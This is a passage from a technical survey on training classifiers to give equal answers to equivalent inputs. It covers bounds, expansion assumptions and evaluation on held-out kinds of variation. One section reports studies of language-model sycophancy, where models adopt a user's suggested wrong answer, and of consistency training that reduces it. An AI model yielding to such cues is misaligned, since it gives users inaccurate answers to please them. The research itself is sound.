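Accuracy with LAM was still rising slowly when every image had a partner. Pairing 5% of the images reduced the error from 16.7% with plain ERM to 11.9%, and pairing all of them reduced it to 9.6%. Some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with backgrounds, so more pairs of this kind would not remove them.

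The test is limited as evidence about unlabelled pairs because its pairs are class-specific, and Gao and colleagues did not repeat it with an all-class penalty. They also did not report variation between runs, and the drop from 86.9 to 86.1 with added data suggests that differences below one point may be noise. The two experiments also differ in data, penalties and test domains, so the comparison between originals and variants is only suggestive.

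### What agreement saves in labels

Pairs can also reduce the number of labels needed. Balcan and Blum's 2010 theory of semi-supervised learning explains this using "compatibility", a measure of how well a classifier fits what the user already believes about the data. Here, a classifier is compatible if it puts both inputs in each equivalent pair in the same class. The learner can use unlabelled pairs to rule out incompatible classifiers, and then needs labels only to choose among the rest.

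Suppose some classifier in $H$ is always right, and we want a source error of at most 3% with 95% confidence. The calculation used for pairs also works for labelled examples, and gives $(\ln 2^{20}+\ln 20)/0.03$, or about 560 labels. If only 32 classifiers in $H$ agree on the pairs, about 215 labels are enough. The pairs reduce the number of labels only slightly if most classifiers in $H$ agree on them, as they would if they all ignored the background.

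*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) points out that Balcan and Blum's bounds require the user to specify compatibility and do not apply to domain adaptation. The calculation above has the same limits, because somebody has to decide which inputs are equivalent and the 3% refers to the source domain.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) works out how many fewer labelled examples a learner needs when it is given every equivalence in advance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The equivalences come from a group of transformations, such as rotations. The orbit of $x$ is the set of inputs that the group can produce from $x$. Each orbit is an equivalence class in the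 sense used earlier, and all inputs in the orbit of a natural example have the same label.

Shao and colleagues define two variants of the VC dimension that count at most one input per orbit. The VC dimension across orbits, $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$, allows any classifier in $H$ to produce the labellings. The VC dimension of orbits, $\mathrm{VC}_o$, allows only classifiers that are constant on each of the chosen orbits. For example, suppose 100 upright images have ten rotations each, and a family of classifiers can label all 1,000 pictures in any way. Its ordinary VC dimension on these pictures is 1,000, but both variants are 100 because they count only one picture from each orbit.

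If some classifier in $H$ is right on all natural inputs and their transformed copies, adding the copies as labelled data requires at most about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\varepsilon$ labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that does not know the group can need on the order of $\mathrm{VC}(H)/\varepsilon$ examples, even when $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ is at most 5. The best possible method needs about $\mathrm{VC}_o/\varepsilon$, which can be much smaller still.

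An example shows why $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ and $\mathrm{VC}_o$ differ. The inputs are the whole numbers from $-2d$ to $2d$ except zero, and changing the sign of a natural input does not change its label. Each classifier in $H$ labels exactly $d$ of the positive numbers "yes" and everything else "no". All the natural inputs are positive numbers whose true label is "no". A method that returns a member of $H$ must label $d$ positive numbers "yes", so it makes many mistakes until it has seen a large share of the natural inputs. But every classifier in $H$ labels $-7$ "no", so if 7 is a natural input, its label must also be "no" by invariance. A method that checks each new input against its equivalent inputs therefore needs no labels.

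Augmentation can also do harm if no classifier in $H$ is both accurate and invariant. Suppose that all natural pictures show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and that $H$ contains only the background rule and its opposite. One labelled picture is enough to choose the background rule, which makes no mistakes on natural pictures. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so the rule and its opposite are each right on exactly half of the pictures. A method that cannot distinguish the originals from the copies then has to memorise each bird's label separately.

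This harm concerns accuracy on natural pictures, the only kind that Shao and colleagues measure. In a domain where birds and backgrounds are unrelated, neither classifier would do well, and learning the birds individually might be better. Shao and colleagues also assume that the full group is known, so no kind of variation can be missing in their theory.

### When deployment pairs come from another distribution

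Let $Q$ be the distribution of deployment pairs. Let $u$ be the share of deployment pairs that training never produces, and suppose that every other pair is at most $M$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Disagreements on the covered pairs then count at most $M$ times as much in deployment as in training, and in the worst case the classifier disagrees on all the uncovered ones. Therefore

$$d_Q(f)\le M\,d_P(f)+u.$$

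In the running example, the 10,000 training pairs gave a bound of 0.17%. Suppose 1% of them change the background and 99% change the lighting, while in deployment each kind makes up half. Background pairs are then 50 times as common in deployment as in training, so $M=50$ and the bound rises to about 8.4%. A classifier can reach this bound if it disagrees only on background pairs. Its disagreements on 0.17% of all training pairs are then 16.9% of the background pairs, which corresponds to 8.4% of deployment pairs. The original formula also gives 16.9% for $m=100$, the expected number of background pairs in the sample. With a source error of 3%, the target error could be as high as 11.4%.

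Getting back to 0.17% would take 500,000 pairs with the same mixture, but only 10,000 if half are drawn from each kind. Multiplying the penalty on the 100 background pairs by 50 would not have the same effect, because there are still only 100 of them, and a larger penalty changes nothing if the classifier already gives both inputs in each pair the same output. If the deployment mixture is unknown, equal shares are a reasonable default. With four kinds of variation in equal shares, $M$ is at most 4 for any mixture of the four, and the bound is at most 0.7%.

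If the training pairs change only the lighting, then $u=50\%$ and the bound is about 50.08%. Ten million lighting pairs would lower it only to 50.0001%. The bound is not overly pessimistic, because the background rule can agree on every lighting pair and still disagree on every deployment pair that switches between land and water. More lighting pairs would not fix this, but a modest number of background pairs would. A trained network may ignore backgrounds anyway, but the lighting pairs don't guarantee it.

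Deciding what counts as covered is harder. A pasted bird lacks the shadows and reflections of a real photograph, so a program that pastes birds may never produce a pair that occurs in deployment, and $u$ would literally be 100%. The calculation above instead groups pairs into kinds and assumes that the classifier disagrees equally often on training and deployment pairs of the same kind. This assumption depends on the classifier as well as the data, and may fail if the network has learned to recognise the edges of pasted objects. Testing directly on deployment pairs, where they are available, avoids the assumption. If the classifier agrees on all 300 of 300 independent deployment pairs, its disagreement rate in deployment is at most 1% with 95% confidence.

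*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) recommends moderate augmentation rather than making it as broad as possible to cover everything. The paper bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data by three terms: how far augmentation moves the data from its original distribution, how much the trained model depends on the particular training examples, and how sensitive the model is to the choice of augmentations. All three are controlled by the group diameter, which is the largest distance a transformation can move an input. A larger diameter can reduce the second term but increases the other two.

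That advice is for performance on the original distribution. For a new domain, the training data may need to move away from that distribution, provided that it moves towards the new domain's.

### Chains of pairs

Training can force two inputs to agree without ever pairing them. If a classifier agrees on $(a,b)$ and on $(b,c)$, it must also agree on $(a,c)$. When agreement is only approximate, the disagreement rates add up along the chain:

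$$\Pr[f(X_0)\ne f(X_k)]\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[f(X_{i-1})\ne f(X_i)].$$

Suppose half of the training pairs show a scene at dawn and at noon, and the other half show a scene at noon and at night. In deployment, the classifier has to give a scene the same label at dawn and at night. The previous bound counts every deployment pair as uncovered. But if the classifier gives different labels to the two images in at most 0.17% of all training pairs, its disagreement rates on the two kinds of pair add up to at most 0.34%, and its disagreement rate between dawn and night can't exceed that sum. This assumes that the same range of scenes appears in both kinds of training pair and in deployment.

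Small errors in the pairs add up. Turning a handwritten 6 by ten degrees leaves it a 6, but eighteen such turns make it a 9. A classifier that gave the same output for both images in each of these pairs would also give the same output for the 6 and the 9.

How many random pairs does it take to link everything? Take one gull on $n$ different backgrounds, and let each training pair consist of two of these pictures chosen at random. The main obstacle is a picture that appears in no pair. One random pair misses a given picture with probability $1-2/n$, so $N$ pairs all miss it with probability of about $e^{-2N/n}$, and the expected number of missed pictures is $ne^{-2N/n}$. This falls to one when

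$$N=\frac n2\ln n.$$

With 1,000 backgrounds, about 3,450 randomly chosen pairs have about a 37% chance of linking them all into one connected set, according to a classical result on random graphs. The chance reaches 95% at about 4,940 pairs. Someone who chose the pairs deliberately would need only 999, pairing one reference picture with each of the others. There are 499,500 possible pairs.

Most of the random pairs are needed only to connect the last few pictures to the rest. With 2,000 pairs, about 98% of the pictures already belong to one connected group, so a classifier that gives both pictures in each of those pairs the same label can give different labels to at most about 4% of random pairs of pictures. This limit holds for any classifier, even one that memorises every picture, but only for pictures of this gull. Without some restriction on the classifier, a second bird would need its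 own pairs.

Connection alone is not enough when the classifier agrees only approximately across pairs. Suppose 500 of the backgrounds are land and 500 are water, and only one of 3,450 pairs crosses between them. Requiring exact agreement on all the pairs could still rule out the background rule. But the rule would disagree on only that one training pair, or 0.03% of them, while disagreeing on about half of random pairs of the 1,000 pictures. That one disagreement would barely increase a penalty averaged over the training pairs.

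### Expansion

To rule out such bottlenecks, Wei and colleagues assume that every small group of inputs has many neighbours outside it. Let $\mathcal B(x)$ be the set of inputs within a small distance $r$ of some permitted transformation of $x$. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap, and $\mathcal N(V)$ contains all neighbours of members of $V$. If $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in class $i$, then $(a,c)$-expansion means that

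$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a,$$

where $c>1$.

Suppose $c=1.5$ and a classifier gives 10% of the waterbirds a different label from the rest. The neighbourhood of this minority contains at least 15% of the class, so at least 5% of the class lies outside the minority but next to it. Each of these inputs shares a transformed version with some input in the minority. The classifier labels the two inputs differently, so its label for the shared version must differ from at least one of theirs. A large minority therefore causes many disagreements. Let $\mu$ be the probability that at least one permitted transformation changes the classifier's answer on a random input. Yang and colleagues use a lemma showing that the minorities of all classes together make up at most $2\mu/(c-1)$ of the data, if $1+4\mu<c\le2$. With $\mu=1\%$ and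 $c=1.5$, this bound is 4%. With only one link between land and water, $c$ would be barely above 1, and the lemma would be almost useless.

Expansion is a stronger assumption than having enough equivalent pairs. If every permitted transformation changes only the background, all the neighbours of a gull's picture show the same gull. The set of all pictures of half the waterbirds then has no neighbours outside itself, so $c$ cannot exceed 1. Expansion requires some pictures of different birds in the same class to be neighbours, for example because small distortions of two similar gulls overlap.

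If it does hold, consistency can nearly determine the classes without labels. Wei and colleagues consider the classifier with the lowest $\mu$ among those that use every class often enough. Suppose $c=1.5$, at most 0.5% of inputs have a transformed version that belongs to another class, and each true class makes up more than 2% of the data. Then this classifier's error is at most 1.5%, once somebody has matched its groups to the class names.

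Expansion can't be seen in a training set. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, each class is normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with variance $1/d$ in every direction. With $r=1/(2\sqrt d)$, the classes satisfy expansion with $a=0.5$ and $c=1.5$. For $d=10{,}000$, $r$ is 0.005, but two sampled points from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, so no two training points are neighbours, and the chains run through inputs that were not sampled. The argument works only if the network is simple enough that consistency around the sampled inputs carries over to the rest of the distribution.

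Wei and colleagues looked for such chains in images from BigGAN, an image generator. They searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images, whereas the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This makes the assumption more plausible for images. However, Wei and colleagues show only typical examples, and transitions between generated images may be smoother than those between real photographs.

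### Separate roles for labelled and unlabelled data

Yang and colleagues use expansion to separate the roles of unlabelled and labelled data. The unlabelled inputs $X^u$ narrow the classifiers to those that give the same answer on every permitted transformation of every unlabelled input, with a margin of $\tau$. The margin measures how much one can disturb the network's layers before an answer changes. From this set, training picks the classifier with the lowest error on $N$ labelled examples. $\mu$ is now the largest fraction of inputs on which any classifier in the set changes its answer under at least one permitted transformation. This is stricter than a disagreement rate, because a single such transformation is enough for an input to count.

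For $K$ classes, and provided that $\mu\le(c-1)/4$, their Theorem 4 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error beyond that of the true classifier is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K\left(\frac{\log K}{N}+\frac{\mu}{\min\{c-1,1\}}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The labels are needed only to match class names to groups, so the part of the bound that shrinks as $N$ grows depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network. Network size affects the bound through $\mu$, which depends on the unlabelled data. The bound on $\mu$ shrinks roughly as $1/(\tau\sqrt{|X^u|})$ and grows with the network's width and weights, so halving it takes about four times as many unlabelled inputs.

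The theorem is more useful as an explanation than for calculating sample sizes. With the constants from the formal version, two classes, $c=2$ and $\mu=0.01\%$, the bound stays above 11% even with unlimited labels. The theorem also covers only new inputs from the training distribution and the permitted transformations. If those transformations don't change the background, a classifier that relies entirely on the background can have $\mu=0$.

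An experiment by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-100 gives a more direct idea of how much unlabelled data help. They started from FixMatch, an existing method for learning from labelled and unlabelled images, and added a consistency penalty on the labelled ones. They used 10,000 labelled images throughout.

| Unlabelled images | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch (%) | 67.74 | 69.23 | 70.76 |
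| FixMatch with the penalty (%) | 71.24 | 72.70 | 74.04 |

Each doubling of the unlabelled data adds about 1.4 points, with or without the penalty. The penalty adds more than 3 points, so FixMatch with the penalty does better with 5,000 unlabelled images than FixMatch alone does with 20,000. All the images come from one distribution, so these gains may not carry over to a new domain.

If unlabelled inputs from the target domain are available, they can supply the missing kinds of variation. Wei and colleagues analyse a method in which a source-trained classifier labels the target inputs, and a second classifier learns to fit these labels while staying consistent under transformations of the inputs. If the first classifier is wrong on 10% of each class, the true classes are perfectly separated and $c=6$, the second has an error of at most 4%, because correctly labelled neighbours outweigh the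 mistakes. However, the theorem holds only for $c>3$, and collecting target inputs makes the problem domain adaptation instead of domain generalisation.

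## Whether learned invariance extends beyond the sampled pairs

The bound for uncovered pairs assumes the worst case, in which the classifier agrees on the training pairs but disagrees on every uncovered pair. Gradient descent does not necessarily find such a classifier. For example, a network that has learned to ignore lakes and forests might ignore beaches too. Only experiments can show how often this happens. Most of the experiments on images use labelled, transformed copies and no consistency penalty, so they are indirect evidence about training on pairs.

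### From common classes to rare ones

A change of lighting affects a photograph of a puffin in much the same way as one of a gull, so a network that has seen thousands of gulls in every kind of light could in principle recognise puffins in any light after seeing only a few. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They kept 4,828 training images of the largest class and only five of the smallest. They then transformed every image at random, rotating the characters in one version of the dataset, changing the brightness of the background in another, and thickening or thinning the strokes in a third. For each version they built 30 training sets, each with the classes in a different random order of size.

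The measure of invariance was the average KL divergence between a network's class probabilities for a test image and for a transformed copy. The divergence grew as the classes got smaller in all three versions. On the rotated characters, for example, the networks tended to be invariant for common classes but not for rare ones. Showing the rare classes more often late in training lowered the divergence but did not remove the trend, since repeating five images adds no new rotations. The trend also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed versions differed. The networks therefore seem to be less invariant on rare classes mainly because those classes' training images vary too little.

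The training set as a whole contained the missing information. Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model, without class labels, to imitate the transformations, then used it to transform images while training the classifier. This made invariance much more even across classes. Average accuracy per class rose from 42.2% to 50.0% on the characters with varying backgrounds, and from 64.5% to 75.2% on German traffic signs. The method did not help on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, perhaps because the generator could not preserve what distinguishes them. Generated images can also reduce accuracy where real variation is plentiful. On the traffic signs, average accuracy per class was 66.2% when images of every class were transformed, compared with 75.2% when only those of rare classes were.

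A collection of unlabelled pairs would have the same weakness if most of its pictures showed a few common species. A generator of this kind could supply pairs for the rarer species. Zhou and colleagues didn't train with a penalty, so their results don't show whether a penalty on gull pairs would carry over better to puffins.

A large training set does not solve the problem if a class lacks one kind of variation altogether. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated every digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to eight angles. They left the upright images of one digit out of the training set and tested the networks on them. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on these images than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the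 data did not help. The task was made harder by the fact that every upright training image belonged to one of the other nine digits, so a network could lower its training loss by treating an upright pose as evidence against the tenth.

More angles did help. With eight angles, the nearest training pose is 45 degrees from the missing one, and with 36 it would be 10 degrees. Perin and Deny explain the improvement with a theory of very wide networks, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. Such a network classifies the missing pose correctly if the classes are distinct enough and the poses close enough together. On this account, the network fills a small gap between similar images without learning a general rule that rotation never matters.

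Results are more favourable in *transfer learning*, in which a network trained on one task is trained further on another. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) uses synthetic images to compare several influences on how well networks do on a new task. Performance depended more on whether the original training included the transformations that the new task required than on the number of training images, the architecture or the relation between the old and new classes. So invariance learned on some objects can be useful for others, at least when the original training covers the relevant transformations thoroughly.

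### From one kind of change to another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dogs and chairs. A network trained on one distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The training slightly improved recognition under a few other distortions and worsened it under others.

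The clearest failure to generalise was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Networks trained on either one scored close to chance on the other, although the two look much alike to people. Adding more distortions to the training set did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise. Both did well on the eight distortions they were trained on but scored 11–14% on the missing one. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

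These networks date from 2018 and learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, so their scores are a poor guide to the error rates of current systems. Large models now train on so many images that it is hard to know which distortions are new to them. But *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still analyses the same distorted images and networks trained on single distortions. Perin and Deny cite a 2025 study by Ollikka and colleagues, in which people outperformed leading networks and most vision-language models at recognising objects in unusual poses.

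One way to avoid the problem is to build the invariance into the network. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) does this for attributes of an object, much as convolutional layers do for shifts of an image. The network then needs no pairs, but its designer has to know the attribute in advance, as does anyone who makes targeted pairs.

### From familiar images to unfamiliar ones

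The images may differ from those used in training even when the kind of change is the same. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared three ways of making a small network invariant to quarter turns or to shifts of MNIST digits. The first network has the invariance built into its first layer, the second learns from transformed copies alone, and the third learns from transformed copies with a penalty on differences between logits. The logit error in the table is half the squared distance between the logits for an image and its transformed copy.

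| Method | Accuracy, turns (%) | Logit error, turns | Accuracy, shifts (%) | Logit error, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 94.6 | 0 | 96.6 | 0 |
| Transformed copies | 94.0 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 50.8 |
| Copies and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 93.1 | 0.01 |

The network without a penalty is almost as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but its logits change a lot when the digit rotates. It seems to learn separate features for each orientation. Moskalev and colleagues then blended the digits with increasing amounts of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and measured how much a rotation or shift changed the class probabilities. The invariance learned from transformed copies deteriorated rapidly even with slight blending. With the penalty, it held up about as well as built-in invariance.

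This is the most direct evidence here that a consistency penalty extends invariance further than augmentation does. But part of the effect may come from the network becoming less sensitive to any change in its input. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest response of each network's output to a small change in the input, and found it considerably smaller with each of three penalties than with transformed copies alone. A network whose output hardly changes with its input will appear invariant on pictures of clothing too. Lower sensitivity may also explain why the penalty lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on turns and 3.1 on shifts.

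Their proof supports a weaker claim. It covers a linear network trained only on the penalty, with an image $x$ and its transformed copy $Gx$. Training shrinks the network's response to changes along $x-Gx$ and leaves its response to perpendicular changes unchanged. The proof therefore shows only that the largest response cannot grow, so the evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from the measurements.

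They also made the penalty strong enough for the network to rely on nearly the same parts of a digit in every orientation, and a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less. Their result for augmentation concerns single networks, but Perin and Deny cite two theoretical results from 2024 showing that, with complete augmentation, an ensemble of networks can respect a symmetry even on inputs unlike the training data.

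### Language models and biasing cues

Researchers have tested transfer between kinds of variation more directly on language models. These models generate text and have no fixed set of outputs as classifiers do, but in the experiments below they answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers can compare their answers to two prompts much as they would compare predicted classes. Each pair consists of a question and the same question with an added cue that should not affect the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Going along with a user's stated view is called sycophancy.

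*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced a simple method for such pairs, abbreviated BCT. The model first answers the question without the cue, and is then trained to give the same answer when the cue is present. This requires no correct-answer labels. Because the targets are fixed in advance, the model can't satisfy the objective by giving one answer to every question, as it could if it were only penalised for disagreement.

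They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 examples with one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on new sets of questions with that cue and eight others. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For the cue "Are you sure?" and the order of two options, they counted how often the model changed its answer. The control in the table is a model trained further on its own answers to questions without cues.

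| Cue | Original (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square beside one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

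BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the held-out cues by 37% on average. Some of this comes from further training of any kind, and compared with the control, the reductions are about 81% and 29%. The transfer was uneven, and Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which cues benefited. They suggest that the order of the options is a hard case because it contains no text for the model to ignore. Pairs for this cue also can't be made in the usual way, since every list of options has some order.

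Varying the trained cue improved transfer to other cues. The training set contained 64 wordings of the suggestion, in different places in the prompt. When Chua and colleagues trained with a single wording, the average effect of the held-out cues fell by only 20%.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sycophancy test on newer models. It also tested activation consistency training (ACT), which resembles feature matching. ACT trains the model so that its internal activations on the text after the cue match the original model's activations on the prompt without the cue. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

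| Model | Original (%) | BCT (%) | ACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on questions without cues changed by at most 2.5 points. The test questions came from a different collection than the training questions, so the learned resistance extended to new questions. But the sycophancy test used only suggested answers, the kind of cue the models had trained on, so it does not measure transfer to other cues.

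### Moving the cue, and cues that are right

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on the same data, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The methods were BCT, ACT, one that matches attention patterns (AttCT), and one that uses reinforcement learning to equalise how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue (RMCT). The only cue in the training pairs was a suggested answer, always placed before the question.

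All four methods made both models follow wrong suggestions less often, but had a weaker effect on five held-out kinds of cue. BCT hardly changed how often Llama followed these cues. The narrower training pairs may partly explain why this result is worse than the one Chua and colleagues had with GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the models and tests also differ.

Moving the trained cue often made the training much less effective. When the cue came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of the harmful cue following. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14–28%. The main exception was RMCT on Llama. In a separate test, its reduction in harmful cue following was only 23 percentage points smaller when the cue came just after the options than when it came first. Changing the cue's wording mattered much less than moving it. For cues before the options, the training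 worked about as well on unfamiliar wordings as on familiar ones.

On questions that the models got wrong without help, the training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. This follows from the objective, which is lowest when the model ignores the suggestion. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result by Tang and Khanna (2026) for two larger reasoning models. Whether this loss of influence is a fault depends on how often users' suggestions are right. If they often are, a suggestion is evidence about the answer, and the prompts with and without it are not fully equivalent.

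A shared mechanism might explain why transfer between cues is partial. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that different cues influence the answer through a mechanism that language models already have before they become chat assistants. Gupta and colleagues took the few attention heads that carry cues to the answer and reset them to the values they have without a cue. This corrected 60–91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after consistency training, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers, so the trained models still used the mechanism. With ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, which suggests that the training weakens a familiar cue before it reaches these heads, and that an unfamiliar cue can still reach them.

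Both models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may learn a more general rule.

### Paraphrased questions

A model that ignores a user's opinion could still change its answer when someone rewords the question. Chua and colleagues tested this with ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, after checking that the rewording did not change the correct answer. They measured the entropy of the ten answers, which is 0 bits if they all agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options.

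| Model | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.01 |
| Control | 1.10 |
| BCT | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.76 |

Training on suggested answers did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases, and the control did equally badly. GPT-4's lower score shows there was room to improve. These measurements are from 2024, and current models may be much less sensitive to wording. The comparison between BCT and the control is more likely to remain valid than the scores, because it tests whether training on one kind of pair reduces another kind of inconsistency.

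### Testing on whole kinds of variation

These results affect how one should test a claim of invariance. The usual practice in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data for testing. For pairs, this checks whether agreement extends to new pairs of the same kinds, but it can't reveal that a kind is missing from the data.

In a hypothetical example, someone collects 3,000 pairs of bird photographs that differ in lighting, camera angle or image quality, and sets aside 300 pairs at random. When the classifier is in use, the background changes too.

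| Kind of change | Training pairs | Disagreements, random test set | Disagreements, deployment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 900 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Camera angle | 900 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Image quality | 900 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Background | 0 | No pairs | 58 of 100 |
| All | 2,700 | 0 of 300 | 59 of 400 |

The classifier appears almost perfectly invariant on the random test set. On deployment pairs, however, its predictions for the two inputs differ 15% of the time overall and 58% of the time when the background changes. Testing on another 3,000 pairs from the same collection would not have revealed this.

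A better test leaves one kind of change out of training entirely. One can train without the lighting pairs and test on them, then do the same for camera angle and image quality. This takes one training run per kind and estimates how well the method handles a kind of change that was absent from training. The estimate applies to the method rather than the final classifier, which will normally be trained on all the available kinds. Testing the final classifier requires at least one kind that is never used to train it.

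Deciding how finely to divide the kinds takes judgement. Treating "noise" as one kind would have hidden the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found, and ignoring the position of a cue would have hidden the one that Gupta and colleagues found. Results by class are also useful, because a classifier can be invariant for common classes but not for rare ones.

A report should give the disagreement rate for each held-out kind, not only the average, and point out the highest. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, the average reduction was 37%, but the reduction was 71% for one cue and 5% for another, so the average would have been a poor guide to a ninth cue.

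An evaluation should also report accuracy, since a classifier that ignores its input gives the same answer to both inputs in every pair. Accuracy may not reveal every such case. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, although its accuracy had fallen by no more than five points. A model that favours D appears unaffected by cues for A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues gave the original model roughly the same bias towards D as a comparison, RMCT's advantage over BCT on held-out cues largely disappeared. It therefore helps to check how often the model gives each answer, and to include some pairs of inputs that should get different answers.

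With language models, the result can depend on how one reads the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the answer implied by the first token differed from the answer in the full response on up to a fifth of prompts. If the model samples its answers, two runs on the same prompt may also differ, so disagreement between equivalent prompts needs to be compared with that baseline.

### An upper limit from zero disagreements

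Finding no disagreements does not mean that the rate is zero. As with training pairs, a classifier with a true rate of $p$ agrees on all of $n$ independent test pairs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit is about 1% for 300 pairs and 3% for 100, so the random test set in the example supports a limit of 1% for the mixture but only 3% for each kind. One disagreement in 300 pairs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

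Testing several kinds of pair requires more pairs of each. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with four kinds the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 20%. Allowing 1.25% for each kind keeps the overall chance to at most 5%. A limit of 1% on every kind then requires about 440 pairs of each, with no disagreements.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so it doesn't apply to 300 pairs made from 30 photographs. It also assumes that nobody used the test pairs to choose the classifier. If somebody trains with ten penalty weights and reports the one with no disagreements in 300 pairs, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.8%. Similarly, once results on held-out kinds of change have guided the choice of penalty or augmentation, they no longer measure how invariant the classifier is to a kind of change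 that played no part in its design.
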